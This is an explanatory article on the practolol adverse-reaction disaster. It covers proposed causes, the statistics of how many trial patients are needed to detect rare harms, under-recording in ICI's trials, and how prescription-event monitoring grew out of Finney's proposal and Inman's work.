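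There are good reasons to be cautious about linking these fibroblast results to the syndrome. Propranolol and paracetamol had similar effects on the cells, although neither is known for producing the syndrome. Practolol also made the cells produce less collagen, which seems to be the opposite of what would cause the excess scar tissue in patients with sclerosing peritonitis. The evidence for unusual sensitivity came from comparing the cells of one person with psoriasis and one volunteer without it. The cells from the person with psoriasis reacted more strongly to both beta-blockers and less strongly to paracetamol. This shows that people's cells can respond differently to a drug, but it does little to explain why a few patients reacted so badly to practolol.

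Nobody seems to have established the cause since. Writers still suggest that antibodies against a metabolite were responsible, but describe this as speculation. A satisfactory theory would have to explain why most patients took practolol for years without harm, why it damaged these particular tissues, and why the abdominal scarring could appear long after the last tablet. None of the proposals from the 1970s explains all three.

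### Was it practolol or beta-blockers in general?

If blocking beta receptors had caused the syndrome, a careful pharmacologist might have predicted it. Søndergaard and colleagues raised one way that blocking them could cause at least the rash. When adrenaline acts on a beta receptor, the cell makes more of an internal messenger called cyclic AMP. A beta-blocker prevents this, and some researchers at the time suspected that skin cells with too little cyclic AMP multiplied too fast, as they do in psoriasis.

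Another short report followed up the link with psoriasis by examining the tissue types of eight patients with practolol rashes, none of whom had psoriasis or a family history of it. Tissue types are inherited markers on the surface of cells, and two of them, HL-A 13 and HL-A 17, make psoriasis about five times as likely. If the patients had shared a marker, doctors could have tested for it before prescribing the drug, but only two of the eight carried either one.

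Experience with other beta-blockers is strong evidence against this explanation for the syndrome as a whole. They all block the same receptors, yet many patients who had reacted to practolol later took another beta-blocker safely. In an American monitoring programme, hospital patients on practolol and those on propranolol had unwanted effects on the heart and circulation about equally often. Practolol also caused skin reactions, even during short treatment, but nobody attributed any to propranolol.

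Doctors published isolated reports of retroperitoneal fibrosis, a related kind of scarring that forms behind the peritoneum, in patients taking other beta-blockers: atenolol in 1978, oxprenolol in 1980, propranolol in 1981 and sotalol in 1982. In 1981 the Committee on Safety of Medicines drew attention to the possible link. But retroperitoneal fibrosis also occurs in people who take no drugs, and with so many patients on beta-blockers, a few cases could be coincidence. None of these drugs turned out to produce the full combination of damage to the eyes, skin and abdomen. Eperisone, a muscle relaxant that is not a beta-blocker, has been associated with the syndrome.

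Some feature of the practolol molecule unrelated to its effect on the heart probably caused the syndrome. By 1970, doctors had been giving patients an earlier beta-blocker, propranolol, for several years. That experience was a good guide to side effects such as slow pulses and tight airways, but it gave no warning of practolol's harm to the eyes and probably made the new drug look safer than it was.

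### What hindsight would have given a test designer

If ICI's toxicologists had been given a full description of the syndrome in 1969, they would have known which harm to look for and how to measure it, and they would have examined their animals' eyes carefully. Judging by the later study that Morris described, they would have found nothing wrong. That result might have reassured them more than having no test at all.

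Test-tube methods would not have helped much either. The fibroblast experiment, used as a screen, would also have flagged propranolol and paracetamol. Looking for metabolites that bind to protein is a more plausible approach, and toxicologists have since studied it in detail. One group measured binding for 42 drugs in human liver cells, in extracts of human liver and in live rats. The amount of binding did not separate the drugs with a safe record from those that carried warnings or had left the market in any of the three. Toxicologists also consider the daily dose and signs of direct damage to cells. Yokoi and Oda, reviewing liver injury caused by drugs, still describe the idiosyncratic kind as unpredictable, even from a drug's chemical structure and biochemical properties. Researchers have studied liver injury far more than the practolol reaction, so a test designer in the 1960s is unlikely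 to have done better.

Hindsight would have been much more useful to doctors running trials in patients, because the reaction was known to occur only in patients. They could have measured tears and asked about rashes. After practolol, researchers studying another beta-blocker, acebutolol, gave 29 people with high blood pressure a full eye examination before treatment and again after a year. Antinuclear antibodies appeared in 23% of the patients, which would have worried anyone relying on blood tests, but their eyes made more tears than before, and none of them developed the syndrome.

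Practolol might well have passed even this test. At a rate of roughly one case per 100 patient-years, the chance of at least one case among 29 people followed for a year would have been only about one in four. Because the reaction often took more than a year to appear, many of the people who would eventually react would still have had healthy eyes when the study ended.

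## Could clinical trials have revealed the harm without looking for it?

A clinical trial can reveal a harm that nobody has thought of if enough patients suffer it during the trial and somebody records it. Morris was talking about the number of patients when he told Parliament that companies would need trials of many thousands to find rare reactions. Richard Doll, who had helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, and his Oxford colleague David Skegg blamed incomplete records. In *The case for recording events in clinical trials* (1977), they argued that recording every illness in the practolol trials "might have revealed the ocular toxicity of practolol" before the drug went on sale.

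### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a drug harms a proportion *p* of the people who take it. Each patient has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding harm, so the chance that all *n* patients in a trial avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one person in 1,000, that chance is 26% in a trial of 300 patients, 63% in a trial of 1,000 and 95% in a trial of 3,000.

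The same formula shows what a trial with no cases can rule out. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if none of *n* patients has the reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. At that rate, a trial would have no cases about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate, less often. (For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05.) So even if a trial of 300 patients has no cases, the drug could still plausibly harm one person in 100.

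One case is also unlikely to worry anybody, because the doctor can put it down to bad luck, but three similar cases might. A trial big enough to produce an average of three cases will still produce fewer than three about 42% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least three, it must be big enough to produce an average of about 6.3.

| Patients taking the drug | Chance of at least one case if the harm affects 1 in 1,000 | Highest plausible rate if there are no cases | Rate that gives a 95% chance of three or more cases |
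|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 48 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 333 | 1 in 159 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 476 |

These numbers include only the patients who take the drug, so a trial in which half the patients take a placebo has to be twice as large.

The Committee on Safety of Medicines received roughly one report of the practolol reaction for every 100 patient-years of British use, but doctors missed many cases. Jachuck and colleagues found skin or eye complications in five of their 51 patients, or about 10%, though in so small a group the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%. The two estimates also measure slightly different things, since the first is a rate per year and the second is a share of patients, some of whom may have taken the drug for several years.

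Either way, the eye and skin complaints were common by the standards of serious drug reactions. If 10% of patients eventually had them, a trial with 63 long-term patients would have had a 95% chance of including at least three cases. If the rate was one case per 100 patient-years, the same chance would have required about 630 patient-years. Morris's "many thousands" is much too high for these complaints, though it is a fair estimate for a reaction that affects one person in 5,000.

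The explanation that trials were too small fits the abdominal damage better. The 197 reports of sclerosing peritonitis amount to about one per 1,300 patient-years, so a trial would have needed nearly 4,000 patient-years for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

### Slow reactions and common complaints

All of this assumes that the reaction appears during the trial. In ten of the 12 Danish patients, it took between 10 and 26 months to appear. Teeling Smith (1980) writes in *Question of Balance* that symptoms often did not appear for two to three years after the first treatment and could still appear up to two years after the last.

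Many trials of heart drugs were far shorter than that. In *A Controlled Trial of Practolol in Mild Hypertension* (1974), Chaput de Saintonge, Roberts and colleagues gave 15 patients practolol and a placebo in random order, for 12 weeks each. The doses went up to 500 milligrams every 12 hours, more than three times the daily dose that most of the Danish patients took. Ten patients completed the trial, and none of those who dropped out had serious unwanted effects. The trial showed that practolol lowered blood pressure, as intended, but a patient who was going to develop dry eyes after 18 months would have left the trial before the symptoms began.

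This kind of trial, called a crossover, has a further weakness when a reaction is slow. Each patient takes one treatment and then the other, and the two periods are compared. If a patient takes the drug first and the reaction appears three months later, it will fall in the placebo period and seem to be caused by the placebo.

For the same reason, patient-years can be misleading. A thousand patients who take a drug for a month add up to about 83 patient-years, and so do 42 patients who take it for two years. The thousand patients are much more informative about an allergic rash that appears in the first week, but they would have been almost useless for detecting practolol's eye damage.

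The second complication is that people get rashes and sore eyes anyway. Teeling Smith reports some calculations by Samuel Shapiro and Dennis Slone of the Boston Drug Epidemiology Unit, who started with an illness that strikes one person in 100,000 each year without any drug. Their example was agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. They worked out how much follow-up it would take to detect various extra risks from a drug:

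| Extra cases caused by the drug | Follow-up needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 4,000 patient-years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100,000 patient-years |
| 1 in 50,000 | more than 1.5 million patient-years |

In the first row, the drug would cause about eight cases, and hardly any would occur without it. In the last row, it would cause about 30, but another 15 would occur anyway, so investigators would need many more cases to be sure the drug had caused any.

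Practolol's most common effects were much more frequent than agranulocytosis, but they were hard to detect because they resembled ordinary complaints that were also common. Suppose that 5% of older heart patients have a rash or an eye complaint during a trial whatever they take. If practolol raises this to 15%, a trial with about 140 patients in each group has an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If practolol raises it only to 6%, the trial needs more than 8,000 patients in each group for the same chance. Whether a trial could have caught the reaction therefore depends heavily on whether the reaction's true rate was closer to 10% or 1%.

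Shapiro and Slone also listed three kinds of harm that nobody can rule out when a drug is new. The first is uncommon effects. The second is effects that appear only after long use, such as the damage to the retina that the malaria drug chloroquine can cause. The third is effects that appear years or decades later, and their example was a cancer of the vagina. Practolol's damage to the eyes and skin fits mostly into the second kind, which a longer trial can detect. The peritonitis was both uncommon and slow to appear.

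### What ICI's trials recorded

Companies were required to report adverse reactions to the regulator, but ICI went further and published its experience with practolol in a medical journal in 1971. As Skegg and Doll summarise it, the paper covered 2,100 patients, of whom 900 took the drug by mouth. Only 223 of them took it for between six months and two years. There were seven rashes of various types and no eye complaints.

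Few of the 2,100 patients took practolol for long enough to develop the reaction, so the trials were less able to detect it than their size suggested. The rule of three puts the highest plausible rate of eye complaints at one in 700 for all 2,100 patients, but at one in 74 for the 223 long-term patients. If only 50 of the 223 had reached 18 months (the published summary gives no figure), the limit for a reaction that takes that long would be about one in 17.

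Too little time on the drug may not fully explain the absence of cases, though. If 10% of patients had eye or skin trouble by 18 months, even 50 patients treated that long should have produced about five cases, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 1 in 200. At one case per 100 patient-years, the 223 patients would have produced about two cases, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 1 in 9. Bad luck could explain the absence only if the reaction was much less common than Jachuck and colleagues found.

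The total absence of eye complaints is also suspicious because some heart patients would be expected to get conjunctivitis or other eye trouble during a trial, whatever drug they took. If just 2% of the 223 long-term patients would normally have had an eye complaint in that time, there should have been four or five, and the chance of none would be about 1%. The most likely explanation is that some of them did have sore eyes and nobody reported it.

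The number of rashes reported was also low, at seven among ICI's 2,100 patients. In the American hospital monitoring programme, doctors attributed skin reactions to practolol in three of 198 patients, or about 1.5%. At that rate, about 30 of ICI's patients would have had them, more than four times the number reported. Three cases are too few for a precise comparison, but the slow onset of the syndrome does not explain the gap, because the American patients also took practolol only for a short time.

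Skegg and Doll blamed the ordinary way of running a trial and did not think ICI had hidden anything. They wrote that in a trial of a new blood pressure drug, doctors ask each patient about symptoms, measure blood pressure in several positions and test for the harms they can predict. If the patient mentions conjunctivitis, the doctor may gently suggest seeing a family doctor. The complaint usually reaches the people running the trial only if somebody suspects the drug.

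Most doctors will consider a drug reaction when they see a rash, but it is very hard to tell whether the drug caused it. Skegg and Doll added that doctors who are enthusiastic about a new treatment may be reluctant to blame it. Although each decision not to blame the drug is reasonable for the patient concerned, together these decisions can keep most of the cases out of the trial's records.

### Recording every event

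Skegg and Doll proposed that doctors in a trial should record every adverse event, whether a rash or a broken leg, and leave the question of cause until later. The doctors would send all their reports to the trial's coordinating centre, which would sort the events into categories and compare how often each occurred in patients on the new drug and in controls. Most events would have nothing to do with the treatment and should be about equally common in both groups. If one type of event was much more common among the treated patients, the investigators would look for an explanation.

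The idea came from the statistician David Finney, who had recommended it in 1965 for monitoring drugs already on sale. The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, which kept systematic records of hospital patients and their medicines, had since provided an example. Of 105 patients who received the diuretic ethacrynic acid by injection, 26% (about 27) had bleeding in the stomach or bowel, but none of the doctors treating them had blamed the drug. The rate among other patients was 4.5%, at which about five of the 105 would have bled.

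The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because doctors chose which patients would get the injection, and they may have chosen sicker people who were more likely to bleed anyway. Still, the doctors had missed a nearly sixfold difference in a harm as obvious as bleeding, because each had seen only a few of the cases.

Skegg and Doll had applied the same reasoning to practolol in the *Lancet* earlier in 1977, comparing eye complaints and rashes in patients on practolol and patients on propranolol. Both drugs slowed the heart and had many of the same uses, so their patients would tend to be similar in age and illness. An excess of sore eyes on practolol would therefore be hard to blame on heart disease or old age. The match was imperfect because doctors preferred practolol for people with asthma, some of whom would also have been prone to eczema and itchy eyes.

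The study detected the reactions in only 71 general practice patients, which suggests that the reactions were common. By the calculation above, a group of 71 patients on a drug has a 95% chance of including three or more cases only if the drug affects at least 9% of patients, which is close to the 10% that Jachuck and colleagues found in their clinic. But both groups were small, and by 1977 doctors had heard of the syndrome and might have been more likely to record a sore eye in a patient on practolol.

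Family doctors' notes can also contain evidence of a harm that the doctors have not noticed. Skegg, Richards and Doll tested this on a larger scale in *Assessment of the "E" book as a tool for drug monitoring*. For two years they linked the prescriptions of 10,453 people to the illnesses their doctors recorded in a practice register called an "E" book. They concluded that the method could detect adverse effects, but too few doctors kept such books for it to find most serious hazards, such as cancer.

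### Would it have worked before 1970?

A trial that recorded every event would still have needed enough patients on practolol for long enough, and a comparison group followed for just as long. Skegg and Doll expected event recording to take extra effort and money but thought it "need not prolong the trial period". That is correct for a reaction that comes on quickly, but in a 12-week trial of practolol, better records would have shown some early rashes and probably little else.

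The 223 long-term patients are therefore the ones who matter. Suppose ICI had followed another 223 patients on propranolol for the same length of time, and every doctor had recorded every rash and sore eye. Suppose also that 5% of patients in both groups would have had such a complaint anyway, and that practolol caused one in another 5%. That second figure is half of what Jachuck and colleagues found, to allow for patients who had not yet been on the drug for long. About 22 patients on practolol and 11 on propranolol would then have had complaints, and the trial would have had roughly an even chance of producing a statistically significant difference. If practolol had caused complaints in only another 1%, the counts would have been about 13 and 11, and nobody would have looked into the difference.

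Looking at everything also produces false alarms. If investigators compare 100 kinds of event between two groups, about five will differ "significantly" by chance, even if the drug does nothing. They can demand a much larger difference before they believe it, but then the trial needs more than twice as many patients to detect the same harm. Otherwise they have to treat each difference as unconfirmed until they check it in another group. Skegg and Doll had this second approach in mind when they pointed out that a suspicion can lead to better monitoring once the drug is on sale, even when a trial cannot settle the matter.

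That is a much lower standard than proof, and it makes their claim about practolol more plausible. A dozen extra cases of sore eyes in 1970 would have given ICI enough reason to ask an eye specialist to examine the patients, even without evidence that the drug was the cause. The specialist might have found that the patients were producing too few tears.

A coordinating centre might also have noticed more than the statistics suggest. Specialists discovered the syndrome in 1974 by noticing unusual cases, not by comparing rates. A centre that received full descriptions from every doctor in a trial would have been in a similar position, and would already have known that all the patients were on practolol. But if the doctors had written only "conjunctivitis" on the forms, the unusual cases would have been mixed in with the usual ones.

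The calculations and what is known of the records suggest that clinical trials might have revealed the harm without looking for it. Event recording alone would probably not have been enough in most of ICI's trials. If the long-term patients had also had a proper comparison group, event recording would have had a reasonable chance of raising suspicion about the eye and skin problems, but a poor chance of detecting the peritonitis.

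### A trial of the right size

After practolol went on sale, investigators in several countries ran a trial large enough to test this. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes 3,038 patients recovering from a heart attack. One to four weeks after the attack, they began taking either 200 milligrams of practolol twice a day or a comparison treatment, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The investigators had planned to include 4,000 patients and treat each for at least a year, but they stopped early because other doctors had reported eye, skin and abdominal reactions to the drug.

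Significantly fewer patients died in the trial's practolol group, and fewer died suddenly. Almost all of the reduction in deaths was among patients whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart. Practolol also reduced angina and abnormal heart rhythms. The investigators thought these benefits came from blocking beta receptors, which other drugs could also do. Because of practolol's severe side effects, they recommended using a different beta-blocker.

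*Practolol in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Walsh, Barber and colleagues, 1976) reports a less encouraging result from a smaller double-blind trial. Two years of treatment did not significantly reduce heart attacks or sudden deaths among 484 patients with coronary heart disease. But the trial shows that keeping heart patients in a controlled study of practolol for two years was practical, and that was long enough for most of the Danish patients' reactions to have appeared.

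The larger trial also contained a sign of harm. Significantly more patients left the practolol group than the comparison group because of suspected adverse reactions. The published summary does not separate eye complaints and rashes from other reactions, so some may have been slow pulses or breathlessness, which any beta-blocker can cause. It also does not show when the difference emerged, which matters because after the first letter in June 1974, doctors in the trial would have been much quicker to suspect practolol when they saw a rash, even without knowing whether the patient was taking it.

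The investigators stopped the trial because of reports from outside it, whatever their own records contained. If about half of the patients took practolol and 10% of those had eye or skin trouble during the trial, there would have been around 150 cases. A comparison of all events would have clearly shown the excess, even if each group also had 75 ordinary eye or skin complaints. At 1%, there would have been about 15 extra cases, and a difference between 90 complaints and 75 could easily be due to chance.

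A trial designed to count deaths and heart attacks had enough patients, a long enough duration and the control group that Skegg and Doll's method requires. It produced evidence on practolol's benefits as such a trial should, but the warning about eye and skin damage came from isolated case reports from clinics. This is the best evidence that a big trial is not enough by itself, although a full count of the events in each group would be needed to show how much earlier the trial could have revealed the harm.

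### Testing the method on another drug

Skegg soon tried event recording in a clinical trial. Simpson, Tiplady and Skegg (1980), in *Event recording in a clinical trial of a new medicine*, studied how zimelidine, a new antidepressant, affected weight and appetite. They gave 24 obese patients zimelidine and a placebo in random order, for eight weeks each, without telling patients or doctors which was which. Every week they asked the patients whether they had had any symptoms or ailments, and recorded every one on a special form. They also went through a conventional checklist of symptoms.

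Nineteen patients completed the trial, and the two methods gave similar patterns overall. But patients had insomnia more often on zimelidine than on the placebo, and insomnia was not on the checklist. A checklist, like a targeted test, can only detect what someone thought to include. Skegg and Doll had warned in 1977 that although checklists bring out more symptoms, they may make the important ones harder to find.

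The trial showed that the method was practical and could find something the checklist had missed, but it could not show much about harms that, unlike insomnia, are rare or slow to appear. With 19 patients, a harm has to affect about one person in seven for a trial to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Zimelidine's maker withdrew the drug in 1983 after doctors linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. That reaction was far too rare for a trial of this size to find, however good its records.

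Recording all events later became normal practice. *Balancing the outcomes* (2004), a guide in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, says investigators should have a system for recording adverse events from the start of a trial. Investigators now classify the events using standard dictionaries, usually by body system, so that they can compare trials. Classifying events this way would have put practolol's dry eyes, rash and peritonitis under three separate headings. Each could still have shown an excess, but investigators would have had to look at individual patients to see that the same people had more than one.

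### Targeting a harm and detecting it

A doctor can record that a patient's eyes are sore without knowing how a drug damages the eye, so a harm that nobody could foresee may still be detectable. People who describe practolol's harm as unforeseeable often treat it as undetectable too. *Question of Balance*, published by the drug industry's own research office, attributes most past drug accidents to a lack of basic scientific knowledge. For practolol, that explains why no laboratory could design a test for the syndrome, but not why 900 patients on tablets had no recorded eye complaints.

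Teeling Smith compares looking for a suspected reaction to looking for a particular kind of needle in a haystack, and looking for an unsuspected one to looking for an unknown foreign object in a whole series of haystacks. The second comparison describes well what a doctor faces with a single patient. A controlled trial makes the search easier because investigators can compare the treated patients with a control group that should be the same apart from the treatment. They only need to notice that one group has more of some problem than the other, even if they don't recognise the problem as a reaction to the drug.

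On the evidence, no test could have targeted the practolol reaction before 1970, but a study might still have detected it. ICI was already following patients for up to two years, and it could have kept better records and added a comparison group. It would probably still have missed the peritonitis, but finding the eye damage might have prevented some cases of peritonitis. If ICI had warned of dry eyes in 1970, the doctors treating Dunlop and Logan's patient in Belfast might have chosen another beta-blocker at the start.

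## How does prescription-event monitoring work, and what did practolol have to do with it?

Prescription-event monitoring (PEM) is event recording for medicines already on sale. A research unit uses prescriptions to find around 10,000 patients who have taken a new drug. Some months later, it asks their doctors what has happened to them since, whether or not anyone suspects the drug was the cause. William Inman, a government doctor who had worked on the Yellow Card scheme from its early years, started PEM at the University of Southampton at the beginning of the 1980s. Practolol made such a scheme politically urgent, but the idea had come from the thalidomide disaster more than ten years earlier.

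### Finney's proposal

The principles of PEM go back to Finney (1965), *The design and logic of a monitor of drug use*. Finney went to Harvard for a year in 1962. The statistics department had no office for him, so it found him one in the medical school's department of preventive medicine. Its head, David Rutstein, suggested that he look into thalidomide and consider what statisticians could do to predict and prevent such disasters. Finney knew nothing about the subject and there were no data to analyse, so he began to work out how to collect some.

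In a 1964 paper, quoted in *A study of automated information processing systems in drug reaction surveillance*, he defined drug monitoring as "any systematic collection and analysis of information from the normal therapeutic use of drugs", with the aim of finding evidence about adverse effects. The definition does not require anyone to suspect a reaction, so the collection includes every patient in the group, even those whose doctors have noticed nothing wrong.

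Finney suggested getting the information from a panel of doctors or hospitals. One way to organise it is to list every prescription and record what then happened to the patient, which is how PEM works. The other is to list every illness and look up what the patient had been taking.

Finney's report on the problem went to the health ministries in Britain and the United States and to the World Health Organization. Dunlop read it, and Finney joined the adverse reactions subcommittee of Dunlop's committee. There, years before anyone knew of practolol's side effects, he helped create the Yellow Card scheme and worked closely with Inman, who later put Finney's theory of PEM into practice.

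### What practolol added

The committee also had evidence from the 1960s that doctors were not sending in enough cards. Crooks (1977), in *The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, describes 53 women who died of blood clots in 1966 while taking the contraceptive pill. Their family doctors knew they were taking it, but had reported only two of the deaths. Pathologists reported another six afterwards. Tierney told Parliament in March 1977 that the committee had spent more than ten years looking for ways to supplement the yellow cards, and that practolol had brought "a renewed urgency" to the search (Hansard).

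Tierney quoted the Medicines Commission, which advised ministers, on how poorly the cards had worked. The committee had received one report of eye damage in nearly three years before the June 1974 letter about practolol and the eyes. Doctors then sent in more than 200 reports of cases they had already seen.

These two failures are different. The doctors of the women who died on the pill knew about both the drug and the death, and many must at least have wondered about a link. At a conference in April 1976, Inman listed "seven deadly sins" that keep doctors from reporting: complacency, fear of being sued, guilt, the ambition to publish a series of cases themselves, ignorance of what to report, diffidence about mere suspicions, and lethargy. Better publicity can help with most of these, and the government tried it by sending every doctor a revised yellow card twice within a year and putting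 reminders in prescription pads. Reports rose markedly in the last quarter of 1976.

Publicity would have helped much less with practolol, because most doctors had not suspected the drug. Practolol therefore strengthened the case for a scheme that did not depend on doctors' suspicions.

Morris drew this conclusion in August 1976, at the end of the practolol debate that Tierney had called. He said that a new system might record "any symptom developing in patients treated with a new drug" instead of relying on doctors' suspicions, and that his department was considering such a scheme on a limited scale (Hansard). By May 1977 three official groups were working in response to practolol. A panel of experts was studying the science of beta-blockers, the Committee on Safety of Medicines was considering how to improve monitoring, and the Medicines Commission was looking at the wider issues (Hansard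 (1977)).

Morris's suggestion was essentially what Finney had proposed 11 years earlier. The practolol case made ministers want it. Britain might well have developed something like PEM without practolol, because people were already dissatisfied with yellow cards, and New Zealand was a pioneer of the same approach, with its own programme for following patients identified from prescriptions. But it would probably have taken longer, since the committee had spent a decade looking for a supplement to yellow cards without adopting one.

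### Rival plans

Over the next few years doctors and officials argued about how to monitor new drugs. Most early plans would have controlled who could get them. Eric Deakins, a health minister, told Parliament in 1977 that the committee might put certain new drugs on a special list, and that doctors could then prescribe them only if they agreed to submit records. The clinical pharmacologist Colin Dollery, in the discussion printed with Crooks's paper, wanted a register of patients and a large initial quota. The drug would not go on general sale until the quota was full, and patients would report their own symptoms by post. Another speaker said the Medicines Commission was working on a scheme to cover the first 2,500 patients to take each new drug.

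Crooks favoured "monitored" or "recorded" release, in which doctors would have to follow up their patients and report events. Lawson and Henry (1977), in *Monitoring adverse reactions to new drugs*, proposed collecting deaths, hospital admissions and outpatient visits from family doctors' record cards once a year for five years. They thought a subgroup of the Committee on Safety of Medicines, a medical royal college or a drug company could run the work, but that none of these was ideal. They saw advantages in an independent body within a university, funded by a central grant, but also in one run by the pharmacists' society or the drug industry's association.

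In the same discussion as Dollery, Inman named most of the features that PEM would later have. He wanted a standard form, a fixed period of follow-up, a set number of patients, and a record of all adverse events, "not merely those events thought to be drug reactions". Ideally, he said, doctors should remain free to prescribe the drug and patients free to take it. The cost also had to be reasonably low. The British effort at the time relied on four people at headquarters and 60 in the field, while the American regulator had just created 600 extra posts.

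Cost was a serious obstacle. Teeling Smith cites an estimate that following 100,000 patients on each of 20 new drugs for three years would cost £240 million a year at 1977 prices. Quotas and special lists could also change what they were supposed to measure. If a drug comes with extra paperwork, some doctors will avoid it and others will keep it for patients they expect to be cooperative, who may not be typical of the people who take it later.

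By June 1979 the Committee on Safety of Medicines was consulting doctors and the industry on a plan to record all significant clinical events in a sample of patients. Vaughan, the health minister, rejected a suggestion that patients should take part more directly. He said patients have difficulty telling an adverse reaction from an illness that would have happened anyway (Hansard (1979)). That is a fair objection to letting patients fill in yellow cards, but a weak one when a scheme records all events, because nobody filling in the form has to make the distinction.

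Inman had meanwhile left government service for the Drug Surveillance Research Unit at Southampton, later renamed the Drug Safety Research Unit. He described prescription-event monitoring (PEM) in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981. The unit was independent of the committee that had cleared the drugs and of the companies that sold them. PEM needed no quotas or special lists, because the National Health Service was already collecting patients' names for another purpose.

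### From the pharmacy to the green form

A pharmacist in England who fills a family doctor's prescription gets paid by sending the form to a central office, which became the Prescription Pricing Authority. Crooks reports that pharmacists in England and Wales dispensed almost 270 million prescriptions in 1974. For each new drug the unit decides to study, the office picks out the prescriptions and passes on the details in confidence.

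This first step supplies the denominator that the yellow cards lack, because the unit knows how many patients received the drug without relying on doctors to volunteer them. The doctors also chose the treatment before they knew they would be asked about it, so the study does not influence who gets the drug. However, a prescription proves only that the patient collected the tablets, and drugs that patients receive in hospital do not pass through the same office. Teeling Smith doubted that the method would be easy to use in other countries, because it relied on the "unique availability" of health service prescriptions.

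Each prescription names the patient and the doctor, so the unit can ask about particular patients. With yellow cards, a doctor who reports nothing may have patients who are well, may not have noticed a problem, or may have noticed one but not sent the card. In PEM, a form returned with no events on it is evidence that a particular patient's notes contained nothing worth listing.

The unit posts the doctor a questionnaire, known as the green form, usually about six months after the first prescription. The doctor goes through the patient's notes, lists every event since treatment began, with its date, and says whether the patient has stopped taking the drug. An event is any new diagnosis, any referral to a specialist or admission to hospital, any unexpected improvement or worsening in an existing illness, or any other complaint important enough for the doctor to have written down. The form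 also has room for suspected reactions, but it is useful even if the doctor suspects none.

With this step, doctors no longer have to suspect a drug before reporting an event. The need to do so had kept most of practolol's harm out of the yellow cards. Now the doctor only has to copy an entry such as "sore eye" from the notes.

Asking doctors directly also brings in many reactions that they suspected but never reported. Martin, Kapoor and colleagues (1998), in *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs*, examined the green forms for ten new drugs. Doctors had listed 3,045 events as suspected reactions, and said that they had sent yellow cards for 275 of them, or 9%. They had reported a larger share of the serious reactions that the drug's official product information did not list, but still only 26 out of 81. Some doctors may have sent a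 card and forgotten to say so on the form, but Martin and colleagues thought this would have made little difference because doctors send so few cards.

When the forms come back, staff at the unit translate the doctors' wording into standard terms from a dictionary of events. They then write to the doctor again about selected events, as *Prescription-Event Monitoring* (2007) describes. This way they can find out what "sore eye" meant, whether the complaint went away when the patient stopped the drug, and what other medicines the patient was taking. The committee's field workers could follow up a yellow card too, but only after somebody had sent one. The unit also collects the outcomes of pregnancies in women who took new drugs, which no national system did when thalidomide was on sale.

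### How many patients, and how many replies

*Post-marketing studies* (1998), a review of the unit's work, reports 65 completed studies, with an average of 10,979 patients in each, and a database of clinical information on more than 700,000 people. By the rule of three, if a reaction occurs in none of 10,979 patients, it probably affects fewer than one in about 3,700, provided that it appears within the period the forms cover. With the Medicines Commission's 2,500 patients, the same result would have ruled out only rates above about one in 830.

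In the ten studies that Martin and colleagues examined, the median exposure was 46,435 patient-months, or nearly 3,900 patient-years. These figures do not show how long each patient took the drug.

Doctors do not have to return the forms, and many do not. In an early exercise covering benoxaprofen and another anti-inflammatory drug, the unit asked 9,000 doctors about 16,000 patients and got back just over 7,000 forms. If there was one form per patient, the response rate was about 44%.

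Missing forms shrink the study, in this case from 16,000 patients to 7,000. A harder problem to correct is that they can bias the rates if whether a doctor replies depends on what happened to the patient. A doctor might be more inclined to reply about a patient who had been ill, or less inclined to find the notes of one who had died or moved away. The unit cannot tell from the returned forms which of these has happened, but it does know how many forms are missing, which nobody can know for yellow cards.

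### Events per thousand patient-months

PEM's main measure is called incidence density. It is the number of events divided by the time that patients spent on the drug, usually expressed per 1,000 patient-months:

incidence density = 1,000 × (number of events ÷ patient-months of treatment)

The unit calculates this for each type of event, for the first month of treatment and again for the later months. A reaction that comes on quickly makes the first figure higher than the second. The patients therefore serve as their own comparison group, which is useful because the study has no placebo.

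Suppose doctors return forms for 10,000 patients on a new drug for indigestion. All of the patients take it for the first month, but some then stop, so the next five months contribute 40,000 patient-months instead of 50,000. The events on the forms include 140 nosebleeds.

| Invented example | First month | Months two to six |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-months of treatment | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Nosebleeds | 60 | 80 |
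| Nosebleeds per 1,000 patient-months | 6.0 | 2.0 |

There were more nosebleeds in the later months, but the rate was three times as high in the first month. At the later rate, the first month would have had about 20 nosebleeds, about 40 fewer than it did. To judge whether chance could explain the excess, the unit can calculate a margin of error for the difference of 4.0 per 1,000. The standard error is √(60 ÷ 10,000² + 80 ÷ 40,000²), which is about 0.0008, or 0.8 per 1,000. The true difference therefore probably lies between about 2.4 and 5.6 per 1,000, and chance is a poor explanation.

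As with practolol, almost no family doctor would have seen more than one case. The early exercise included fewer than two patients per doctor, and doctors would have had no reason to connect an indigestion drug with nosebleeds.

Nobody at the unit needs to suspect that the drug causes nosebleeds either. The staff do the same calculation for every term in the dictionary, which includes "nosebleed" simply because people have nosebleeds. PEM can therefore, in principle, pick up a harm that nobody has named, provided the harm takes a form that a doctor would write down and occurs more often than expected.

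Researchers next compare the new drug with other drugs. If patients starting an older indigestion remedy had only two nosebleeds per 1,000 patient-months in their first month, the new drug would look like the cause. If they also had six per 1,000, the cause might be something the two drugs shared, or something about people who have just gone to the doctor with indigestion.

Figures for two hay fever drugs illustrate both comparisons. Among about 9,550 patients on cetirizine, doctors recorded drowsiness 42 times in the first month and 13 times in the next five months, which gives rates of 4.4 and 0.3 per 1,000 patient-months. Among about 9,300 patients on loratadine, they recorded it 12 times in the first month, a rate of 1.3. Drowsiness was already a known effect of antihistamines, but the figures show that the method can detect a real early effect and distinguish between two drugs used for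 the same complaint.

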